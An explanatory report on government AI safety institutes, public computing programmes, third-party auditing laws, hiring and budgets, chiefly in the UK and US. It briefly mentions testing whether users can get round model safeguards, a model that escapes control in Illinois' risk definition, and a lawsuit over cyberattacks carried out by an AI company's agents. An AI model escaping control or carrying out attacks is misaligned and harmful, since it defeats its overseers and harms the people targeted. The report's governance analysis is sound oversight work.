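# National AI safety institutes and public computing programmes: purpose, operation and effect on state capacity

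## What are AI safety institutes and public computing programmes?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. A public computing programme is a government scheme that provides researchers, public bodies or small firms with processing power for AI work. Most of these bodies date from 2023 or later. By then, a small number of companies were training the most capable models. They had the computing hardware, many of the specialists and sole possession of the models until release, so governments had little choice but to ask them what a new model could do.

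An institute reduces that dependence by giving ministers staff who can test a model themselves. A computing programme gives people outside the companies, mostly academics, computers to study and build models. The two sometimes overlap. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists priority access to the country's public AI supercomputers among its resources. It is harder to say whether the two together enable a government to find out for itself what an AI system can do and to act on the answer. Most of the evidence comes from the United Kingdom and the United States, which differ sharply.

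### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which sets the threshold at the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". A model can therefore stop being a frontier model because a better one has appeared, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

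An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests or filters that block requests before they reach the model.

DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI built with the American institute and released in October 2026, measures both a model's ability and its safeguards. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally got half the answers right, and the best got about two-thirds. Models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. Scale kept the questions private because a model trained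 on them could score well without having the ability being tested.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, run or test AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform very many simple calculations at once. Training compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A GPU that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to do that many. Ten thousand such GPUs at full speed would take under twelve days, and somewhat longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A university with a few dozen GPUs therefore cannot repeat what a frontier company does, which is why governments have started to buy machines for researchers.

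### How the bodies came about

The institute model came from Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, announced in November when the UK hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the "first wave" because the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced them all.

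Others adapted the idea. The European Union launched its AI Office in early 2024 with a much broader job, and Singapore gave the role of a safety institute to an existing research centre. Governments set up an international network of institutes at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The network first met that November. By August 2025, its members also included Canada, France, South Korea, Australia and Kenya, as *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) reports.

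The institutes' names have changed more than their functions. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". People in the field still use "AI safety institute" for all such bodies.

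The computing programmes developed separately from the safety institutes. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers together, began in 2018 and took on a specific AI role in 2024. The UK government announced its AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded AI supercomputers, in 2023. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers compute, data and models, in January 2024.

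| Body or programme | Country | Founded | Parent department | Legal powers over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | United Kingdom | November 2023 (taskforce: April 2023) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None; tests by agreement |
| CAISSI | United States | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce | None; voluntary agreements |
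| Japan AI Safety Institute | Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | None |
| EU AI Office | European Union | Early 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models; can demand information and propose fines |
| Digital Trust Centre | Singapore | 2022 (institute role: May 2024) | Infocomm Media Development Authority | None |
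| AIRR | United Kingdom | Announced 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None; allocates computing time |
| NAIRR | United States | January 2024 (pilot) | National Science Foundation | None; allocates computing time, data and models |
| EuroHPC Joint Undertaking | EU and participating states | 2018 | Joint body of the EU and participating states | None; buys supercomputers and allocates time on them |

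### What the institutes do

Araujo, Fort and Guest's study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, remains the most useful overview of what the early institutes had in common. It divides their work into research, standards and cooperation, all of which involve evaluation.

Research includes both testing models and working on methods. By May 2024 UK AISI had tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, and could carry out long sequences of actions on their own. It had also tested how easily users could get round the models' safeguards. One British project on methods studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Developers might one day have to present a safety case before releasing a system.

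Standards are guidance on how others should test and manage models. A recent example is *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent agency. CAISSI invited public comment on the draft in November. "Uplift" means the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Such guidance is not binding, but it matters because evaluations that measure uplift differently cannot be compared, and a company can then choose the method that makes its model look best.

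AI safety institutes cooperate with companies, researchers and other governments. The British and American institutes agreed early on to exchange staff and run at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes.

The scheme describes the institutes as they were in 2024, and even then it overstated what some of them did. Araujo and colleagues noted that only the United Kingdom had published significant work on concrete evaluations, and that Japan's institute had said it would do no research and development of its own. The American mandate has since changed. The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also include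 comparing American systems with those of adversaries and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last duty is closer to trade diplomacy than to the cooperation Araujo and colleagues had in mind.

### Regulators, funders and auditors

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out that the US road safety agency runs cars with dummies inside them into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Unlike that regulator, an AI safety institute does only something like the crash test. It cannot order a recall or hold back a release. The EU AI Office, the exception in the table, is a regulator that also has some of an institute's functions.

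Araujo and colleagues regard the lack of powers as partly an advantage, because a body that cannot punish anyone needs less procedure and draws fewer political fights, so it can stay small and move quickly. They add that companies may open their models to it anyway, for fear of stricter rules if they do not. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on companies actually fearing regulation, and British ministers have sent mixed signals. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In August 2026 her successor in the AI brief, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation (eWEEK, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). In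 October, Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reported that the government was planning changes to legislation as part of a wider security package. Yet on 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's evaluators.

An AI safety institute employs its own researchers to study what the government needs to know, whereas a research funder pays other people to answer questions that those people have mostly chosen themselves. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a research funder, and its *Super Intelligence* page describes how it carries out its mission by funding proposals from scientists across the country. UK AISI does some of both. It gives out more than £15 million in grants, but it also has over 100 technical staff, who do the testing.

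Private auditors do the work most similar to that of the institutes, and they may soon outnumber them. In September 2026 leading American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge whose text appears in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Each company agrees to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its own controls operate as intended. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, whereas an institute reports to the government and assesses the model's abilities as well as the company's controls. Even an excellent audit under the accord could therefore leave ministers no better informed. RedState, a conservative outlet friendly to the initiative, notes that the accord also sets no standard for the auditor to apply.

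### The four parts of state capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Here it means the ability to find out for itself what AI systems can do, and to act on what it learns. Its four parts are people, tools, access to models and authority to act.

People are specialists working for the government who can design and run an evaluation and tell a real result from a fault in the test. Tools include testing software, question sets that no model has seen, secure facilities and compute. Testing uses compute because evaluators may have to run a model through long tasks hundreds of times to measure its success rate reliably.

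Access is the permission and technical means to examine a model, preferably before release and in a version without its safeguards, because a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell what the model would do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Authority is the power to act on the results, for example by delaying a release or requiring a repair. A minister, regulator or legislature can hold this power instead of the institute, provided that the findings reach them in time and in a usable form.

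A government can have some of these parts and still lack the others. The British institute has people, tools and a good deal of access. But MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, concluded in July 2026 that the British institute still depended on companies' cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action. In the EU, the AI Act gave the AI Office legal authority, but a right to inspect models is of little use without staff who know what to look for. Araujo and colleagues judged in 2024 that the office was unlikely to work at the forefront of evaluation, given its resources, its staff and its access to the leading companies.

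In the United States, government access to AI models has grown faster than the staff to test them. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre test models before release. Five months later, ABC News reported that the centre had lost staff and had no permanent head.

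Compute is perhaps the part of state capacity most easily mistaken for the whole, because a government can simply buy it. But a researcher with a large allocation on a public supercomputer still cannot examine a closed model, which stays on its developer's servers. The researcher can examine an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but the problem then becomes one of authority. The American centre assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after its release in June 2026. Whatever such an assessment finds, no government can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

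The parts help one another slightly. Good staff make companies more willing to share a model, and plentiful compute helps attract good staff. An institute's findings can also influence people who have authority it lacks. In late November 2026 UK AISI wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it said it was highly uncertain. On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and put the subject at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. The letter had no legal force, and a prime minister with other priorities could have ignored it.

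## Why would a government want its own AI experts?

Without its own AI experts, a government has no way of noticing when a company's account of what its new model can do is incomplete. Companies will often answer officials' questions honestly, but an honest answer can still leave something out.

### What officials cannot learn by asking

The British institute began with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a post on the OECD's website. Surprise is likely because developers know much more about their models than officials do. They know what data they used, which tests they abandoned, and how the models behaved before they added safeguards. Developers also have reasons to present their models well, since customers, investors and regulators read the test results.

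A company can mislead without falsifying anything, by choosing a test that makes its model look good or by ending its tests once the results seem acceptable. Its reports can also overstate a model's dangers, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, which helps to sell it. Officials therefore cannot correct for bias by assuming that every company report slightly understates the risks.

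Test methods raise a separate problem because they are close to what economists call a public good, something that many people can use without using it up and that is hard to withhold from those who have not paid. Suppose a reliable method of measuring whether a model helps a novice build a weapon would cost 10 to develop, and five companies would each gain 4 from it (the figures are invented). The method is worth 20 to the five together, but no company will spend 10 to gain 4, and each would rather another paid.

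Companies fund some testing because they need it to improve and sell their products. They have least reason to fund tests that mainly produce bad news about their own models. *AI Safety Institutes*, written after the Seoul summit of May 2024, noted that developers' evaluations followed no standard approach to quality or consistency, as one would expect if nobody had enough reason to pay for a common one. The public-good argument fits testing methods better than question sets, which somebody has to keep secret. Rival companies are unlikely to trust one another to do that. A public body could do it, although Scale, a private company, already does so for DualChem.

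Some tests also require classified knowledge. A tester can judge a model's advice on making a weapon only by knowing what works, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. Even a list of good questions could reveal what weapons specialists worry about. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that, for this reason, only authorised government bodies may conduct certain national security evaluations. A government could give security clearance to a few outsiders, but it would still need cleared staff to choose them and read their results. This is a strong argument for having experts somewhere in the state, but a weaker one for a separate institute, because a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency might run the same tests.

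Finally, a state that cannot judge expert advice depends on whoever gives it. Illinois legislators faced this problem in spring 2026, when they considered whether to make AI companies hire outside auditors. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private firms would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that legislators had looked into the matter and found enough capable firms, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. Judging whether anyone can competently audit a frontier model takes technical expertise, and legislators without it have to rely on other people's claims.

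### What a test is worth: an invented example

A small calculation shows how much a government might gain from testing a model itself. All the figures are invented and are not evidence of how dangerous real models are.

In a hypothetical set of 100 new models, 10 have a dangerous capability. Releasing a dangerous model causes society a loss of 100, and holding back a safe one causes a loss of 20 in benefits. Nobody can tell which models are dangerous without a test. Releasing them all causes a loss of 10 × 100 = 1,000, or 10 per model. Holding them all back causes a loss of 90 × 20 = 1,800, or 18 per model. Without a test, releasing them all is therefore the better choice, even though it lets through every dangerous model.

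Now suppose the government has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and correctly clears 90% of safe ones. It catches 8 dangerous models and misses 2, at a cost of 200. It also wrongly stops 9 safe models, at a cost of 180. The total is 380, or 3.8 per model.

The developer's own test catches only 40% of dangerous models but clears every safe one. This pattern is plausible for a company that loses sales from every false alarm and bears only part of the harm from a miss. Six dangerous models get through, and the expected cost is 6 per model.

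| Arrangement | Cost per model from dangerous releases | Cost per model from safe models held back | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, release everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No test, hold everything back | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Developer's test | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Government's test | 2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Both tests, hold back if either raises an alarm | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Either test, but nobody can stop the release | 10 | 0 | 10 |

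The row for both tests assumes that whether one test misses a model is independent of whether the other does. If the government repeats the developer's methods, its test will tend to miss the same models, and the gain from adding it will be smaller.

The developer's test cuts the expected cost by 4 without any public staff. The government's test is therefore fairly measured by the further reduction of 2.2 that it brings, which depends on the government's competence. If the government wrongly failed more than about 22% of safe models, instead of 10%, the country would do better to rely on the developer's test.

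The last row assumes that the government cannot block a release and that the developer releases the model whatever the test finds, so neither test lowers the expected cost. In practice a developer may delay a release voluntarily, so a test by a body without legal powers can still have some value, but that value depends on the developer.

### Company tests and non-profit evaluators

Company self-testing has advantages because developers have full access to their models and can start testing during training, when problems are easier to fix. The White House accord, signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, combines self-testing with an outside audit. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works.

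The arrangement leaves most of the judgement with the companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor, and the signatories will meet to set standards themselves. Regular meetings could ease the public-good problem, since companies that agree on a method can share its cost, but they do less about the information gap, because the same companies choose what to measure. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said of her auditing bill in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

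Non-profit evaluators, of which the American organisation METR is one of the best known, have no product to sell and can specialise in testing. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to examine a model has a reason not to annoy that company. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories would keep working with them. The remark, quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, deserves weight because it reflects badly on Saurous's own field.

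Government institutes that test by agreement face the same pressure. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises the worry that institutes need good relations with companies to get access, but that close relations could undermine their impartiality. Unlike METR, a government has access to classified knowledge and can change the law. A non-profit, however, can publish findings that would embarrass a minister. The two could usefully check each other, but a government would still need someone who could understand the non-profit's findings.

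### Paid auditors: Illinois and California

Illinois became the first US state to require frontier developers to pay for third-party audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The requirement applies from 2028 to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to write and publish a framework that explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous. Every year, the developer must hire an auditor to assess its internal controls and check whether it has substantially complied with the section of the law on the framework and related reports. The developer must give the auditor all the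 material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

These are sensible protections, but the auditor checks the company's conduct, and the audit section doesn't require the auditor to test the model. A developer could write a modest framework, follow it and pass. An annual audit may also come months after a model's release. In the invented example, the audit would make it more likely that the developer really ran its own test, but it wouldn't necessarily raise the share of dangerous models that the test catches.

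The state learns less than the auditor does. The developer redacts the report itself to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, then sends it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full version. The drafters may have expected officials to see one occasionally, since the law exempts unredacted reports they hold from freedom-of-information requests. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue.

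California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, will require AI auditors to register from January 2029 if they sell audits in the state that assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit.

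A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but SB 813 offers an incentive, because a company sued over harm from its model can cite an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

### Who checks the auditors?

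Under the White House accord, nobody in government has that job. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves open who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord's terms clearly show the gap she describes.

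Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Perhaps few firms meet this standard. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack AI expertise, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. This view is less optimistic than Didech's. Independence is also harder to maintain when a small pool of auditors serves a few very large clients, because losing one client could seriously harm an auditor's business.

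California's answer is a public registrar, the Government Operations Agency, which will be able to investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them for enforcement. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. But much of what an auditor must file to register is paperwork, such as certifications and a standard operating procedure. An official can confirm that a procedure exists without knowing whether it would find a dangerous capability.

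In November 2026 an expert panel that Newsom had convened recommended going further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists proposals for the state to set baseline standards itself and to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies. Assignment would address the pressure that Saurous described, since an auditor would no longer need a developer's goodwill to get the next job. The legislature has yet to act on these recommendations. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license auditors.

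The more seriously a government takes supervising auditors, the more it needs people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. It may need fewer than if it did all the testing itself, as a financial regulator needs fewer accountants than the firms it oversees. But it still needs them, and it would want them to repeat some of the tests.

### Objections

Some critics think that institutes duplicate the work of existing agencies, which may already have the resources to do it. Araujo and colleagues, whose study Iyer summarises, reply that overlap is not necessarily bad, partly because the multilateral organisations that might take on the work are often slow. The invented example provides a better reply, because adding the developer's test to the government's lowers the expected cost from 3.8 to 3, provided that the two tests fail in different ways. The same reasoning is an argument against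 having two public bodies run near-identical tests. A country with few specialists may well do better to put them in an existing agency.

Another complaint is that a focus on "safety" pushes other harms aside. Illinois's audit law, for example, counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve a mass-casualty weapon, certain unsupervised criminal acts or a model that escapes control. A model that treated thousands of job applicants unfairly, one at a time, would fall outside the definition. Defenders can answer that secret knowledge and public authority matter most for severe risks, and that other regulators already deal with discrimination. This is a fair defence of a narrow institute, but those other regulators will then need some AI expertise of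 their own.

A more practical worry is that slow government testing delays useful products. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on super intelligence, has argued that adversaries would not wait if the United States slowed down. In the invented example, the government's test loses its advantage over the developer's if waiting for the result costs more than 2.2 per model on average, about a ninth of the cost of holding back a safe model. A public tester therefore has to be quick as well as accurate. It can save time by testing during development, or by letting low-risk releases go ahead while testing continues.

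Testing can also create false confidence. Of the 83 models that the government's test clears in the example, 2 are dangerous. The developer's test clears 96, of which 6 are dangerous. If people respond to a pass by dropping other precautions, each miss will do more harm. Once the harm from each miss rises from 100 to about 167, the developer's test leaves society worse off than no test. The government's test does so only once the harm reaches 410. Desai describes how this could happen with audits. A firm examines a narrow set of controls, and customers take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. California's rule that reports must state their limits should help if customers read that part of the report.

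The remaining objection is that liability law and self-policing are enough. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to test its model properly, and it knows that model better than any official does. Kupor pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws in an October 2026 interview that MeriTalk reported. In November, California's Attorney General tested this use of liability law by suing OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents had carried out.

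Liability works well when a company expects to pay for all the harm it causes. It may expect to pay less, because the damage could exceed its assets or victims may be unable to prove the cause. Suppose the developer in the example bears the full cost of holding back a safe model, which is 20, but only part of the 100 in harm from releasing a dangerous one. Of the 17 models that fail the government's test, 9 are safe and 8 are dangerous, so holding them all back costs the developer 9 × 20 = 180. Releasing them all is cheaper for the developer if it expects to pay less than 180 / 8 = 22.5 for each dangerous model. Courts also act after the damage is done, and they need experts to establish what the developer should have known.

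Self-policing has the weaknesses of company testing, and even its supporters allow for stronger measures. The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Kupor's case rested partly on liability, but he also said that his task force was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims independently. The task force's report is due in early February 2027, 120 days after the president announced the task force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

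## How do the institutes find specialists, and what do they cost?

A government has to hire people whom AI companies also want, whether it tests AI models itself or supervises private auditors. The companies pay far more and hire faster. The British institute has nevertheless built a sizeable technical staff, mostly by bypassing ordinary civil service rules. The American centre has a much smaller budget and has been losing staff.

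### Pay, speed and vetting

UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even a $2 million package is about ten times the institute's maximum. Much of the difference comes from shares, and no public employer can offer anything similar. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and the newspaper reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Shares worth $10,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth about $2.25 million at that price, ignoring dilution from later share issues.

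A government department also has to fit its salaries into a hierarchy. In February 2026 the science department advertised for a director general whose responsibilities would include the institute, AI regulation and online safety. The post offered £174,000 and came with a team of 500, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. If the department matched company pay, some of its researchers would earn more than ten times as much as the director general.

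Hiring also takes time. British departments must normally recruit on merit through fair and open competition, but AI specialists are used to a faster process. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) puts the normal time from application to starting work in their field at one week. The Commission regulates civil-service recruitment, so it was acknowledging that its own usual process suits these candidates poorly.

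Security vetting rules out some candidates. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level ten years or more. In some advertisements it asks for five years for the middle level. Not every post needs vetting, and the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. An American leads its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. But in May 2026 the institute was accepting only UK nationals for two engineering posts on its chemical and biological team. It therefore has the fewest candidates for some of the work that may depend on classified knowledge.

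### How the British institute hires

The institute raised its recruitment problem with the Commission in 2024. The law allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The science department argued that it had to build the team urgently and could not find the skills elsewhere in government. The Commission then piloted "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people within agreed limits on the type of role and selection method. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. As the institute reported on how it used these approvals, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions allowed to the department. It has since extended class approvals to other organisations.

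Open competition exists partly to stop officials from giving jobs to their friends, so outsiders need a way to check how the institute uses its exemptions. The Commission monitors the exemptions, but it publishes individual exceptions only at Pay Band 2 (director level) and above. Most researchers are presumably below that. The Commission and the institute both call the pilot a success, and both have an interest in doing so. Their account doesn't include the number of people hired or how long each appointment took.

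The hiring process is still fairly long. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement that closed in August 2026, lists a written application, a screening interview, a take-home exercise and three further interviews. Candidates would struggle to complete these steps in a week, and security clearance takes additional time.

Exceptions are also temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* includes among its examples the short-term need for statisticians to complete a census, and AI, where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit". Unlike a census, the testing of new models is a continuing need. A temporary appointment brings in an expert quickly but doesn't settle who will do the job afterwards.

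The institute deals with pay by adding a large allowance to an ordinary civil-service salary. The August advertisement lists the full scale:

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Allowance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | 39–47% |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | 44–50% |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | 41–46% |
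| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | 40–45% |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | 49% |

Without the allowance, a Level 4 specialist would earn less than the £54,415 offered for a non-technical post in the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* advertisement. The government contributes 28.97% of base salary, excluding the allowance, to the pension. At Level 7, this is about £21,600 a year, but it would be £42,000 if the allowance were included. Few private employers contribute even the lower amount, so comparing salaries alone still slightly exaggerates the gap between government and private pay.

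The institute also offers researchers benefits other than pay. They can work on models before release with plenty of compute, publish some of their results, and advise the Prime Minister's office. Some call the job a "tour of duty". Early access to models helps with recruitment as well as testing, so a company that withdrew it would make the institute less attractive to work for.

Well-known researchers and officials probably help attract others. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and the interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Experience at an AI company is useful for testing that company's models, but it can create conflicts of interest.

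The AI Security Institute, which describes itself as "like a startup in the government", is part of the science department but has its own technical pay scale and hiring process. *Director AISI*, a Civil Service job advertisement from June 2026, describes two equal leaders, a chief research officer in charge of the science and a director in charge of policy, national security and operations. This lets a scientist lead the research without also running a government office, but the two leaders can disagree and leave staff waiting for a decision.

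Some people join the institute on secondment from other employers or on consulting contracts, rather than as permanent civil servants. In May 2026 it advertised a six-month post on a team that studies how AI influences people. The post was at the lowest level of the technical scale and was aimed at recent master's graduates and early doctoral students. Someone appointed for six months can finish a study but adds little lasting expertise to the institute.

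### Headcount and turnover

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the predecessor of the AI Security Institute, had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a minister's answer recorded by Parallel Parliament. The institute says it had more than 30 by May 2024, and it opened a San Francisco office partly to recruit more. The science department's annual report for the year to March 2026 gives a figure of over 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026). The advertisement for a director gives a figure of about 200 people, including policy and operations staff. The New York Times' figure of roughly 100 employees probably counts only technical staff.

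"Technical" is a broad term here. The programme manager in the August advertisement is on the technical pay scale but need not be a machine-learning researcher. A large testing project may need such a person, but probably fewer than 100 staff can design an evaluation and spot a fault in it.

These headcounts also don't show how many people leave. By November 2026 the institute's careers page listed Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Two senior departures over three years don't establish a turnover rate. They would be unsurprising at any research organisation, and an institute that recruits people for a limited period should expect them.

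Slow hiring does more harm when turnover is high. Suppose an institute has 100 technical staff who stay for two years on average. It then has to replace 50 people a year to remain the same size. If each post stays empty for three months, the institute loses 12.5 years of work annually, an eighth of its technical capacity. If it fills each post in a week, it loses about one year of work. The two-year stay is invented, but the example shows why exemptions from slow recruitment procedures could matter as much as a higher salary.

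Short stays have some benefits. Former staff take their knowledge of testing into companies and universities, and new arrivals know how the latest models work. But an institute will lose expertise unless it keeps enough permanent staff to maintain its tests and teach newcomers how to run them.

### Staffing in the United States and the European Union

Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that his government also struggled to hire people who could easily earn more in the private sector. He too wanted specialists to come for tours of duty. He agreed that the American centre could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

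ABC News reported the centre's loss of staff in November but did not say how many people had left. The centre may also have lost some of its leadership to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report in The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. They may still work on testing there, which would keep their expertise within the government.

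Losing even three people is a considerable setback for a body of this size. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the centre's $10 million budget would pay for 40 staff and leave nothing for compute or contractors. A larger budget would help, but it might not be enough to keep experienced people if the leadership keeps changing.

The EU AI Office recruits under the European Commission's staff rules, which normally require citizenship of a member state. This excludes most British and American specialists, whereas UK AISI can sponsor foreign researchers for many technical posts. The doubts Araujo and colleagues raised about the EU office's staffing matter more than they would in Britain, because the office must enforce a law and cannot limit itself to the models it has time to study.

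### What the institutes cost

Budget comparisons often mix yearly funding with multi-year totals or promised money. The figures below are yearly where the source gives a period. Conversions use a rate of about $1.33 to the pound, which The New York Times' figures imply.

| Body or work | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million ($88 million) | One year | Existing budget |
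| UK AISI, extra money | £120 million ($160 million) | Not given | Pledged in October 2026 |
| CAISSI | $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Allocated |
| CAISSI, under a House bill | $20 million | One year | Proposed |
| UK research on AI and jobs | £10 million ($13 million) | One year | Pledged in October 2026 |

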